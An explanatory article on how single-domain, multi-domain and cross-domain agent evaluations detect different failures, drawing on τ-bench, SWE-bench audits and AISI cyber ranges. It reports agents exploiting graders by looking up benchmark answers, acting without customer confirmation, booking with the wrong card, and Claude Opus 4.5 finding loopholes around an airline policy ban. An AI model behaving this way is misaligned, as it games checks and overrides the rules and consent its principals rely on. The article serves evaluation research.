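# Multi-domain and single-domain evaluation of AI agents: which failures each one detects

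## What is being compared

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it acts on an environment over several steps instead of returning a single piece of text. Companies use agents to repair code, search the web, answer customers and book travel. A test of an agent can draw all its tasks from one area of work, include a few tasks from each of many areas, or use tasks that each span several areas. Agents fail in different ways in different settings, so this choice largely determines which failures the test can detect.

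### A small example

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests how an agent handles requests from airline customers, such as moving a basic-economy ticket to an earlier flight. The *environment*, meaning everything the agent can observe or change, is a simulated airline with 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has 13 tools, six of which write to the database, and it talks to a customer simulated by a second language model. Its prompt contains the airline's policy, which forbids modifying a basic-economy flight, allows any booking to be cancelled within 24 hours of purchase, and requires an explicit yes from the customer before the agent changes anything. The booking software does not enforce the ban on modifying a basic-economy flight, so an agent that ignores the ban can still change it. In the paper's example, the agent should refuse the change and offer to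 cancel the ticket and book a new one.

The *harness*, also called a scaffold, is the software around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory, retries and stopping rules. In τ-bench, the harness puts the policy into the prompt and ends the run after 30 actions. As Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together.

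A *run* is one attempt at one task, and its *trajectory* is the full record of messages, tool calls and results. A *grader*, which may be a program, a model or a person, decides whether the run succeeded. The τ-bench grader is a program that compares the final database with the one correct end state and searches the agent's messages for facts the customer needed, such as a price. In an example from Anthropic, an agent writes "Your flight has been booked" but the database holds no reservation. The τ-bench grader would fail that run. The rest of the trajectory does not affect the grade.

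### Where one domain stops and the next begins

A *domain* is an area of work with its own tools, data, rules and standard of success. Airline support and code repair differ in all four, so they are separate domains. Airline support and retail support, both of which are in τ-bench, are harder to classify.

Airline and retail can fairly be considered one domain, customer service. They share a harness, a simulated customer and a type of grader. Both policies require the agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing the database, to make one tool call at a time, and to transfer to a human only when it cannot handle the request itself. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) uses only the airline tasks to represent customer service, but also lists retail among the domains it has yet to cover, so the boundary is unclear even within one paper.

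The case for two domains rests on an experiment in which Yao and colleagues deleted the policy from the prompt and ran the tasks again. GPT-4o, then a leading model, lost 4.4 percentage points in retail (61.2% to 56.8%) and 22.4 in airline (33.2% to 10.8%). The retail rules are close to common sense, so the agent mostly managed without them, but it could not guess a baggage allowance that varies with cabin and membership tier. An agent that ignored its policy would therefore score almost normally in the retail test and far below normal in the airline test, which is a good practical reason to score the two separately. The contrast depends on the model, however. GPT-3.5 lost 5.5 points in retail and only 1.2 in airline, probably because it could not apply the airline's rules even when it had them.

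Later versions of the test define domains narrowly. *CAST* (2026) describes an extension, τ-trait, that treats retail, airline, telecom and telehealth as four domains. In the telecom part of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, both the agent and the customer can use tools, as in a technical support call, according to *MUA-RL* (2025). Adding a customer who can act is arguably a bigger change than moving from retail to airline.

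The scores in Yao and colleagues' paper may also show a *model–domain interaction*, a difference between models that changes in size or direction from one domain to another. Mistral Large beat Mixtral 8x22B by 13 points in retail but trailed it by 9 in airline. With 50 airline tasks, 9 points is fewer than five tasks, so the reversal may be noise. Alternatively, a *general factor*, a single statistical dimension, may account for most of the differences between models across many benchmarks. If so, adding domains barely changes the ranking of models, and how tasks are divided into domains matters less for ranking them.

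Programming languages also make it hard to decide what counts as a separate domain. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed team, takes a task previously tested in Python, repairing a reported fault in a code repository so that the tests pass, and applies it to seven other languages. Using the OpenHands harness, Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 52.2% of the Python issues, 21.9% of the Java issues and 2.2% of the TypeScript issues. These results date from early 2025 and are a poor guide to current models. The paper's three explanations for the gap are still useful: the new issues were harder (77.1% were medium or hard, against 61.2% in the Python set), the harnesses had been developed around Python, and the languages have their own difficulties. Only the third explanation is a reason to treat another language as a new domain.

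The paper's detailed results partly separate the effects of language, issue difficulty and harness. On issues that human annotators labelled easy, the same agent resolved 71.6% in Python, 32.1% in C++ and 2.8% in TypeScript, so the mix of difficulty cannot fully explain the gaps between languages. Replacing the OpenHands harness with SWE-agent raised the model's TypeScript score from 2.2% to 11.2% but lowered its Rust score from 15.9% to 6.7%. Part of the apparent effect of language therefore comes from pairing a particular language with a particular harness.

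The Seed team sorts its eight languages into four "language domains", with Python and Java together in one of them. It would be equally defensible to count one domain, since the standard of success is the same for every language, or eight, since each language has its own build tools. A workable rule is to treat two sets of tasks as separate domains if a failure of interest could plausibly occur in one and not in the other. By that rule, airline and retail are two domains in a test of whether an agent obeys its policy, but perhaps only one in a test of whether it asks permission before acting.

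### Three designs

A *single-domain benchmark* takes all its tasks from one domain. The standard example is *SWE-bench* (2023), which has 2,294 real issues from 12 Python repositories. A *multi-domain suite* covers several domains, with each task belonging to one of them. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023) released an early suite, *AgentBench*, two months before SWE-bench. They objected that most agent benchmarks covered a single environment. AgentBench has eight, including an operating system, a database, a card game and a web shop.

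Some well-known tests are hard to classify as single-domain or multi-domain. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes GAIA, also from 2023, as a set of tasks with short verifiable answers that test general assistant ability and often need tools, but Kapoor and colleagues classify it under web navigation. τ-bench, from 2024, covers airline and retail, which can be counted as two domains or as two parts of one. The suites of 2025 and 2026 are much broader. Kapoor and colleagues gathered nine existing benchmarks from four domains, and *OmniaBench* (2026) sorts 1,431 tasks into 90 broad and 354 narrow domains.

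*Breadth* is the number of domains that a test covers. *Depth* is the number, length and quality of the tasks and repeat runs within one domain. Both draw on the same budget, and a broad suite can have very few tasks in some domains. For example, τ-trait has 218 tasks but only 18 in telecom, so a single task changes the telecom score by more than five points.

A *cross-domain task* requires the tools, data or rules of two or more domains. Suppose the airline customer has her own assistant, which must move her flight, shift a meeting in her calendar and claim the extra fare under her employer's expense rules. The assistant might pass separate tests of booking, scheduling and expenses and still claim the wrong amount because it failed to carry the new price from the airline's site to the expense form. Adding more domains to a multi-domain suite would not expose this error, since each of its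 tasks stays within one domain.

Toolathlon and MCP-Atlas are recent tests that require agents to work across applications. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, MCP-Atlas tasks require coordination across different servers, each of which is a set of tools that an outside service offers to the agent. Whether two servers count as two domains again depends on how "domain" is defined, but a calendar and a contact list probably do not.

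### Four kinds of failure

A *failure mode* is a recurring way in which runs go wrong, such as dropping a constraint or calling the wrong tool. One could list dozens, but when choosing an evaluation design it helps to start with broader categories, because graders treat unfinished tasks, harmful side effects, illegitimate passes and unreliable successes differently.

Most scores measure how often agents fail to complete tasks. Yao and colleagues read 36 retail runs that failed because of GPT-4o's own mistakes. In just over half, the agent gave a tool a wrong argument or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In a quarter, it took the wrong type of action, and in the rest it completed only part of a compound request. For example, one customer wanted the address corrected on all her orders, but the agent corrected it on only one.

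An agent can also cause harm while doing what the customer asked. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that booked flights with the wrong credit card. A grader that compares databases gives such a run a zero, the same score as a run in which the agent gave up after one message, although an airline would regard the two very differently. If the database does not record the harm, the run passes.

In an illegitimate pass, the grader accepts a result that the agent reached in a way the task forbids. Kapoor and colleagues caught agents looking up a benchmark's answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, instead of solving the task. Yao and colleagues acknowledge a milder version in their own test, where an agent could process a return without the customer's explicit yes, against the policy, and still get full marks.

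Unreliable success means that an agent completes a task on some runs and not on others. No single trajectory can show this, so evaluators need separate measures for it. *Pass@1* is the chance that one run succeeds, *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and *pass^k*, which Yao and colleagues introduced, is the chance that all k runs succeed. If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a pass^3 of 0.75³, or about 42%. Its pass@3 is about 98%.

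Benchmarks report the average of these figures over many tasks, and the average depends on how the failures fall. Take two agents on a test of four tasks:

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% chance of success on every task | 75% | 98% | 42% |
| Always solves three tasks, never the fourth | 75% | 75% | 75% |

With one run per task, an evaluator could not tell them apart. Real agents fall in between. GPT-4o had a pass@1 of about 61% on the retail tasks and a pass^8 of about 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so its failures must have been concentrated in some of the tasks. To estimate pass^k, evaluators run each task n times, where n is at least k, and count the successes, c. They divide the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n, then average the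 results over tasks. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that customers rely on every time.

### What detection requires

A test detects a failure only if the failure occurs during the test, the grader or a reader of the trajectory notices it, and whoever interprets the result correctly attributes the failure to the agent. The probability of detection is therefore the product of the probabilities of these three steps, each conditional on the steps before it.

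Whether a failure occurs during a test depends on the tasks. An agent that forgets the second half of a double request will never do so in a test made of single requests, and Yao and colleagues found that agents succeeded less often as retail tasks required more database changes. Whether anyone notices a failure depends on the grader and on whether someone reads the trajectories. If an agent processes a return without the customer's confirmation, the failure occurs in the test but goes unnoticed until someone reads the conversation or writes a check for it.

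Failures caused by faults in a benchmark are mistaken for agent failures more often than one might expect. Yao and colleagues examined 40 failed GPT-4o runs and traced four to a typing error or an ambiguity in the simulated customer's instructions, leaving 36 genuine failures. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks lists 24 of the 50 as having known faults in grading or specification. The UK's AI Security Institute warns that bugs can block an agent partway through a task, in which case the pass rate understates the agent's ability.

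When Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.5 on the airline section of τ²-bench, the model looked for ways around the ban on changing basic-economy tickets. Sometimes it cancelled the booking and made a new one. Other times it paid to upgrade the cabin, which the policy allows for every ticket, and then changed the flight, which the policy allows for every cabin above basic economy. The grader expected a refusal and marked these runs as failures. It is hard to say whose failure this was, because the model got the customer her flight within the letter of the rules, but the ban was meant to prevent that outcome. Anthropic then rewrote the policy to forbid every path to a modification, and the behaviour stopped. Anthropic advises against using the airline section to compare models or to measure how well they follow a policy.

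## Listing the failures to look for and where each one shows

An evaluator choosing a design needs a list of failures to look for. People who write one from memory tend to list the failures they already expect, so researchers build the list by reading the trajectories of real runs. This is slow, and the list depends a lot on which runs they read.

### From trajectories to categories

Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) describe the process in detail in *AGENTRX*. They collected 170 failed trajectories: 39 from the retail tasks of τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent; 42 from Flash, a group of agents that works through troubleshooting guides when a cloud service breaks; 44 from Magentic-One, in which one agent assigns web, file and coding work to several others; and 45 from two earlier collections of failed runs.

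The annotators started without categories. They read each trajectory step by step, marked every point where the agent failed to make progress towards a correct outcome, and described the failure in a short phrase. They merged phrases that described the same thing into categories and stopped when new trajectories added none. Then they froze the definitions and applied them to the 45 trajectories from the earlier collections, which they had not used to develop the list. The published shares account for 44 of those 45, so the categories seem to transfer reasonably well.

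The final list has nine categories:

- ignoring instructions or an agreed plan
- inventing information
- making a malformed tool call
- misreading a tool's output
- planning for the wrong goal
- lacking information that the user has not given
- receiving a request that no tool supports
- hitting a safety block or access restriction
- hitting a system fault, such as an unreachable server

This scheme's failure count includes missing information, missing tools, blocks and server faults, which are not obviously the agent's mistakes.

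Each trajectory gets one label, which describes its critical step, the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover. In one Magentic-One run, the coordinating agent wrongly believed that a PDF had downloaded and planned on that basis. Much later, at step 51, a safety filter blocked it and it gave an unsupported answer. The correct label is invented information, because the agent had already made the error it never recovered from when the filter blocked it.

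Giving each run one label makes counting easy but leaves out many failures. The 44 Magentic-One runs contained 295 failures, almost seven per run, while the 39 τ-bench runs contained 52. If an agent recovers from six mistakes but not the seventh, the label covers only the seventh. The other six may still matter to an evaluator, since an agent can recover from a mistake when the software returns an error message but carry on when the software returns none.

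Three annotators independently labelled the same 30 trajectories. Their average Cohen's kappa was 0.89, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That is high, but the trajectories came from the sources the annotators had used to write the definitions, so newcomers applying the list to a new domain would probably agree less.

Reading each trajectory once took 20 to 24 minutes, or 62.5 hours for all 170. At the same speed, reading 40 failed runs in each of ten domains would take almost 150 hours.

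Barke and colleagues also tried to automate the work. Their program writes checks from the tool definitions, any policy, and the trajectory itself. It tests each step against them and passes any violations to a judge model, which picks the critical step and its category. With GPT-5 as the judge and the best configuration for each source, the program chose the right category in 47% of τ-bench runs, 46% of Magentic-One runs, 59% of runs from the earlier collections and 66% of Flash runs. The judge alone was right between 31% and 59% of the time. A newer judge might do better, but at this accuracy the program is more useful for pointing a reader to a suspicious step than for estimating how common each failure is.

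### How the categories change the counts

On the same retail tasks, Yao and colleagues had attributed just over half of GPT-4o's own failures to wrong tool arguments or wrong information given to the customer. Barke and colleagues did not label the critical step as an invalid tool call in any of their 39 retail runs. Both findings can be right, because Barke and colleagues count a tool call as invalid only when it is malformed or fails the tool's checks. If the agent sends a well-formed request to exchange the wrong shirt, they look for the cause elsewhere, perhaps in a misread list of products.

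The two groups also differ on how often failures stem from the customer. Barke and colleagues attribute a third of the retail failures to missing information from the user, whereas Yao and colleagues traced only four of 40 failures to faults in the simulated customer's instructions. The runs and definitions differed, so neither figure refutes the other. Still, an evaluator's choice of which figure to rely on would change what they fix.

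Two of the nine categories are common in all four sources: misread tool output (21% to 34% of failures) and ignored instructions or plans (18% to 33%). Other categories vary widely by source. Safety blocks and access restrictions caused a fifth of the failures in Magentic-One, as one would expect of an agent that browses the open web, and none in τ-bench or Flash. Missing information from the user caused a third of the failures in τ-bench and none in Magentic-One.

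These figures suggest that some failures are specific to certain domains, but each source also used its own agents and harness, which could account for some of the differences. The samples are also so small that one run changes a τ-bench share by 2.6 percentage points.

### Failure shares in four domains

A cleaner comparison would test the same models in every domain. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) set out to do this with GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. Their tasks covered web navigation, an operating system's command line, database queries and "embodied" control of two simulated robot arms. They started with short tasks that an agent could solve and lengthened them in stages. Of the 3,132 resulting trajectories, 1,995 were failures, which a judge model sorted into seven categories.

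| Domain | Runs | Success rate | Main labels, as shares of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 767 | 24.1% | Planning 74.9%, environment 11.3%, memory 6.2% |
| Operating system | 2,146 | 40.3% | Planning 36.7%, instruction 25.9%, environment 17.3%, memory 15.1% |
| Database | 84 | 36.9% | Planning 79.3%, false assumption 7.5% |
| Embodied | 135 | 42.2% | Planning 94.9% |

"Environment" covers disturbances, such as a slow-loading page, and the agent's failure to notice that a command had no effect. "Instruction" covers instructions that were unclear or that the agent only partly understood. "Memory" covers information the agent lost because the history grew longer than it could keep.

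Planning errors made up 94.9% of the failures in the test of robot tasks, while the command-line test revealed four kinds of failure. The robot figure reflects the harness more than it reflects robot tasks. The agent wrote its whole plan in advance as a list of actions, and the simulator then executed it. The agent received no feedback that it could misread and had no long interaction in which to lose track of anything, so planning was almost the only thing that could go wrong.

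The failure breakdown for database and embodied tasks covers only GPT trajectories, so an evaluator can't separate the effect of the domain from that of the model. This could matter, because the two models failed differently on operating-system tasks. Planning errors made up 57.7% of GPT's failures and memory errors 24.6%, whereas Claude's failures were most often labeled environment (44.3%) or instruction (23.4%). An evaluator who tested only one model would have misjudged which failures are typical of operating-system tasks. In web tasks, by contrast, planning accounted for more than 72% of both models' failures, which makes it more likely that the domain or its harness is responsible.

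The judge is another weak point. Wang and colleagues compared its labels with a human annotator's on 40 trajectories, about 2% of the number it labelled as failures. Agreement (kappa) was 0.84, but two human annotators agreed with each other at only 0.61 on a shared set of 40. So the judge may reproduce one person's habits better than it identifies causes that people in general would agree on. Forty trajectories are also too few to check the rare categories in four domains.

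Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. Wang and colleagues put memory limits, forgotten constraints and false assumptions at 27.5% of all failures, but at 20.8% for GPT and 6.6% for Claude. No weighted average of those two figures can reach 27.5%. One chart caption also names GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the models in the text. The shares above are therefore best treated as rough.

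These problems matter for dropped constraints, which Wang and colleagues call "catastrophic forgetting". In one of their examples, an agent filters a shop's products for new items and, many pages later, puts a refurbished one in the basket, although the instruction is still in its context. They conclude that such forgetting is a dominant bottleneck. But subtracting memory limits from their breakdown by model leaves about 2.5% of GPT's failures and 4.4% of Claude's for forgetting and false assumptions combined. The data don't show whether agents rarely drop constraints in these tasks or the judge classifies most cases under planning or instruction.

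The evidence for an effect of task length is stronger. In the embodied tasks, the GPT models' success rate fell from 93% at the shortest length to 41%, 26% and 7% as tasks got longer. Claude's fell from 96% to 26%, 11% and 4%. Both would have looked reliable on the shortest tasks alone. Testing longer tasks in one domain can therefore expose failures that testing equally short tasks in more domains would miss.

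### Research papers and bug reports

Failures also appear outside benchmark runs. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, October 2026) compares 397 failure records from research literature with 1,196 episodes from GitHub, where developers share code and report bugs. The study applies the same list of 65 failure types to both.

Failures of an outside tool or service make up 26.3% of the GitHub episodes and 2.8% of the literature records. Misuse of a tool by the agent makes up 14.9% of the GitHub episodes and 2.8% of the literature records. Planning failures are more common in the literature, at 8.1% compared with 0.7% on GitHub. Overall, 77.3% of the GitHub episodes arose while the agent was carrying out its task, rather than while it was interpreting the goal, planning or writing the final answer. In the literature, the share was 30.7%.

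Agents in real use may plan badly more often than bug reports suggest. Li and colleagues warn that the gaps show which failures are visible in each source, not how common they are. Developers file a bug report when they notice that something has broken. A failed call to an outside service leaves an error message, so it is easy to notice, report and trace. A bad plan may leave only a poor answer, and the user may try again without reporting it.

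Researchers who read trajectories can see the agent's plan, but many of them test agents in environments where outages can't happen. The airline in τ-bench, for example, is simulated on the evaluator's own computer, so its booking service will not change its interface overnight. Planning failures can therefore occur in 0.7% of GitHub episodes and make up well over half of the failures in some of Wang and colleagues' domains without the two figures contradicting each other.

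The gap in the execution stage stayed between 43 and 47 percentage points when Li and colleagues reweighted the 229 repositories, left out the ten largest and merged repeated mentions of a failure, so the contrast does not come from a few large projects. The coding is less certain than these figures suggest, since two human annotators reached a kappa of 0.65 on failure type in a sample of 150 GitHub episodes. That is respectable agreement with 65 types to choose from, but it is too low for small differences between types to mean much.

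An evaluator could reasonably use trajectories to find the agent's errors of judgement, and bug reports or deployment logs to find failures in the systems around it. The largest group of GitHub episodes contained 771 in which the agent was taking an action in the middle of a task, and 61% of these had causes outside the agent. If an agent will depend on services that sometimes fail, its test should include some of those failures.

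### Four candidates for failures that recur

Some failures may occur in every domain an agent works in. The most useful candidates are the four failure archetypes that Roig (2025) describes in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* after reading 900 trajectories. The trajectories come from three models, each run 30 times on each of ten scenarios, which involved creating files, extracting text, analysing spreadsheet data and querying databases.

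One failure is **acting before looking**. IBM's Granite 4 Small guessed the names of database tables when it could have listed them, and it succeeded in 13 of 30 runs in one scenario. When the prompt told it to inspect the database first, it succeeded in all 30.

**Substituting for missing data.** When asked about companies that were not in the database, DeepSeek V3.1 sometimes chose a company with a similar name and reported that company's figures. A hint to inspect the database first, and to answer zero if the company was absent, raised its average score from 53% to 87.5%.

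**Distraction by irrelevant material.** In a scenario with unnecessary tables, DeepSeek V3.1 failed 10 of 30 runs. Each time, it multiplied the order value by a price from one of those tables. Granite made the same mistake in some runs.

**Fragile execution under load** covers malformed tool calls, endless loops and poor recovery from errors. Granite once left out a closing brace in a tool call and failed to fix it in 19 more attempts before the run ended.

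However, all ten scenarios involve files and data, and every run used the same tools, so the 900 trajectories cannot show that the archetypes occur in customer service or code repair. The models are from 2025 and ran without extended reasoning. Roig's results also show that a model's good habits do not always carry over, even to similar work. DeepSeek V3.1 checked which region codes existed before it filtered a database in 27 of 30 runs of one scenario, but in a scenario with four spreadsheet files, all ten of its failures came from not checking the values in the data.

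It seems wiser to test for the four failure archetypes in each domain than to assume that testing one domain is enough. This takes little effort, because an evaluator can set up the conditions that expose them. For example, an airline customer can ask about a reservation that does not exist, and a code repository can contain two configuration files with similar names, only one of which the program reads.

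### Matching failures to designs

A list made only from failed runs misses failures inside successful ones. Barke and colleagues collected only failed trajectories, and Wang and colleagues attributed causes only to failures. If an agent completes its task but also changes a file it should have left alone, and the grader does not detect the change, the people who write the categories never see the run. They also never see a run that passes because the agent exploited the grader. Roig read passing runs as well, and found that Granite had guessed table names even in database runs that it went on to solve. Anyone who makes a list for a new domain should also read passing runs.

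Inconsistency is absent for another reason. It is a property of a set of runs, so it has no critical step. Roig gives eight scores for DeepSeek V3.1 on the scenario with missing companies, and they range from 12 to 20 out of 30. Chance alone would produce roughly that spread in scores from 30 runs at a success rate of 53%.

None of these studies ran the same agents through a single-domain benchmark, a multi-domain suite and a set of cross-domain tasks, so the choice of design for each failure in the table below, and the reason for it, are inferences. The last column gives what researchers have measured or observed about the failure.

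| Failure mode | Design most likely to show it (inferred) | Why (inferred) | Evidence on the failure itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning errors | Single-domain benchmark with tasks of increasing length | With the tools and rules held fixed, a fall in success points to the length of the plan | Measured: the largest category in all four domains of Wang and colleagues, though the harness explains much of the embodied figure |
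| Dropped constraints | Cross-domain tasks | The agent must keep applying a rule from the start of the task after it has moved to other tools | Measured, with conflicting results: 18–33% of failures in Barke and colleagues, who also count departures from a plan; under 5% for each model in Wang and colleagues |
| Tool errors | Multi-domain suite | Each domain brings new tools and new forms of output to misread | Measured: misread output causes 21–34% of failures in Barke and colleagues; malformed calls cause at most 2% |
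| Domain rules broken | Single-domain benchmark | It takes many tasks under one detailed policy to reach the rare rules | Measured: removing the policy cost GPT-4o far more in airline than in retail, according to Yao and colleagues |
| Loss of state over long tasks | Cross-domain tasks, or long tasks in one domain | The agent must carry facts from one application or stage to the next | Measured: memory failures are 18.3% of GPT's failures and 2.2% of Claude's in Wang and colleagues |
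| Collateral edits | Single-domain benchmark whose grader compares everything before and after the run | The grader must know what should have stayed the same, which takes detailed work in each domain | Observed, not counted: Kapoor and colleagues found bookings on the wrong credit card |
| Exploiting the grader | Multi-domain suite, with people reading passing runs | Different graders have different weaknesses, and a single benchmark exposes only its own | Observed, not counted: Kapoor and colleagues caught agents looking up a benchmark's answers |
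| Inconsistency | Single-domain benchmark with many repeat runs | Repeats of the same task separate an unreliable agent from a hard task | Measured: GPT-4o's pass^8 on retail tasks was far below its pass@1, according to Yao and colleagues |

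## Testing one domain in depth

A single-domain benchmark is well suited to detecting policy violations, unintended edits and inconsistency between runs, because its makers build only one environment and can keep adding tasks and repeat runs to it. They can also afford to hire domain experts, who are most useful for catching wrong answers that look right.

*AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that help maintain the cooling equipment of data centres. One task asks how much energy Chiller 9 will use in a given week. The agent has a forecasting tool, so it can easily produce a number. But the power sensor read zero for most of the week before because the chiller was not running, so the correct response is that the data don't support a forecast. A grader who knew nothing about chillers might well pass a run that reported a plausible figure.

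The benchmark's 141 scenarios took 18 months of work with reliability engineers, who specialise in how machines break down. Each scenario comes with a description of what a correct run should contain, and a judge model compares the agent's trajectory with that description. To choose the judge, Patel and colleagues had four domain experts grade 40 tasks. GPT-4.1 matched the experts only 69% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44, so they used Llama 4 Maverick, which agreed with the experts much more closely. A team testing agents in twenty domains would need experts in all twenty to check its judge this way.

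A large set of tasks also reveals different kinds of failure that an average hides. Granite 3 8B, a small IBM model, solved 19 of 23 tasks that involved time series and 18 of 22 about how equipment fails, but only 2 of 36 that involved work orders, the records of maintenance jobs. Its overall score would be a little over half. If a broad suite had tested industrial maintenance with five of these tasks, picked at random, it would have had roughly a one-in-ten chance of including no work-order tasks.

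Testing one domain in depth makes it feasible to run each task repeatedly, though evaluators don't always do so. Patel and colleagues argue that industry needs pass^k, but they report pass@1 by default.

### How SWE-bench lost its value

Code repair has probably been tested in depth more than any other domain. SWE-bench builds each task from a fault that developers have already fixed through a *pull request*, a proposed change to a project's code. The agent gets the text of the original bug report and the code from before the fix, but never sees the tests that grade its work. Some of those tests fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. Others, called regression tests, pass both before and after a correct fix, so they catch damage to the rest of the program. The agent solves the task only if every test passes.

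This design supplies thousands of expert-written tests at almost no cost. But the developers wrote the tests to check one particular fix, so they may reject other correct fixes. In 2024, OpenAI hired software engineers to review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers reviewing each, and kept 500 that seemed fair. Scores on the resulting benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, became standard in announcements of new models.

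By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) investigates whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark. The audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

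In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a correct fix with any other function name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. One task described a single fault in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a pull request that had fixed three. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

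The 82 faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. An agent that repaired everything correctly but could not guess the hidden requirements might therefore score at most about 84%, and the best score was already close to that.

Some agents did meet the hidden requirements, which raised the suspicion that they had seen the solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not call for. The model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had added this parameter, so it had evidently learned about the fix in training.

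To see how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce parts of the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a code change and the exact comment above it, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a fix when given only the task's ID. Nobody knows how many points memorization added to each model's score, so even comparisons between two models were hard to interpret. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks.

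OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracted that recommendation about five months later, in July 2026. Scores on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and a new audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of them broken, while a review by software engineers, five to a task, found 249. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they would not catch any broken tasks that the filter missed.

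The audit of SWE-bench Verified started from problems that a model had failed, so it was suited to finding tests that rejected correct solutions. The later audit also found tests that accepted incorrect solutions because they checked too little of what the task asked for. The engineers found this fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent review found it in 4.1%. If 30% of tasks are broken and an agent passes 80.3% of all tasks, it must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes could be due to lenient tests, and others to lucky guesses or memories of the original code.

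Developers and researchers had worked on this one domain for years before the faults became clear. The audits depended on dozens of runs per problem and on engineers who could tell a correct fix from an incorrect one. Few evaluators would examine twenty coding tasks in a broad suite that closely, and a suite that takes its tasks from an existing benchmark inherits their faults.

For about 18 months, companies reported SWE-bench Verified scores as a measure of coding ability. Despite the benchmark's depth, a rise of a few points could have come from better engineering or from better recall of training data. An evaluator who uses a well-known benchmark should look for a published audit and read some passing runs before trusting small differences. For new tests, OpenAI now favours tasks that experienced developers write specifically for them, which cost more than tasks taken from public code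 but are less likely to have appeared in training data.

### Where long runs stop

A pass-or-fail score may be enough for a short repair, but it discards most of what happened on a task that would take a person days. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sets such tasks in *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks where it tests whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones, so an agent gets credit for partial progress.

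AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in three of ten runs. Every earlier model had a success rate of zero, but they differed in how many steps they completed. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 steps, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview.

Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 total steps, so its seven unfinished runs must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. Perhaps both models tend to get stuck on the same difficult stretch and Mythos Preview sometimes gets past it. The averages aren't enough to confirm this, because two runs that stop at steps 5 and 31 also average 18. To find out which skill is missing, an evaluator needs to know where each run stopped and what happened just before.

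AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed every run in April, but AISI found that it had got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections, so the failures provide little evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems. Any long task has this problem, because an early failure hides whatever would have gone wrong later. Evaluators could reduce it by starting some runs partway through, with the earlier steps already done.

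A month later, in tests described in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. Two equally capable models would differ by three or more completions in ten about a quarter of the time, so these results don't firmly establish which is more capable.

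Step counts remain useful for models that can't finish. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol later got the best result on The Last Ones, and that GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5.

Tasks this long are expensive to build, and AISI has only two ranges. It considers that too few to estimate how fast the length of tasks that models can complete is growing, so it uses a suite of shorter tasks instead. But only six tasks in that suite would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt.

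The ranges also lack the active defenders an attacker can face on a real network, and an agent loses nothing by setting off an alarm, so a careless run can score as well as a careful one. AISI concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but does not conclude that it could attack a well-defended one. AISI expects undefended ranges to stop distinguishing between the strongest models, and it plans to add defences.

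### What a narrow set of tasks hides

A benchmark can give a misleading picture of how agents fail even if it has many tasks, repeated runs and a careful grader. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on machine learning research. Each of its 30 core tasks comes from a published study of how language models behave. The agent gets the research question and the datasets but not the study's method or conclusions. It must plan an experiment, write and run the code, and report its findings.

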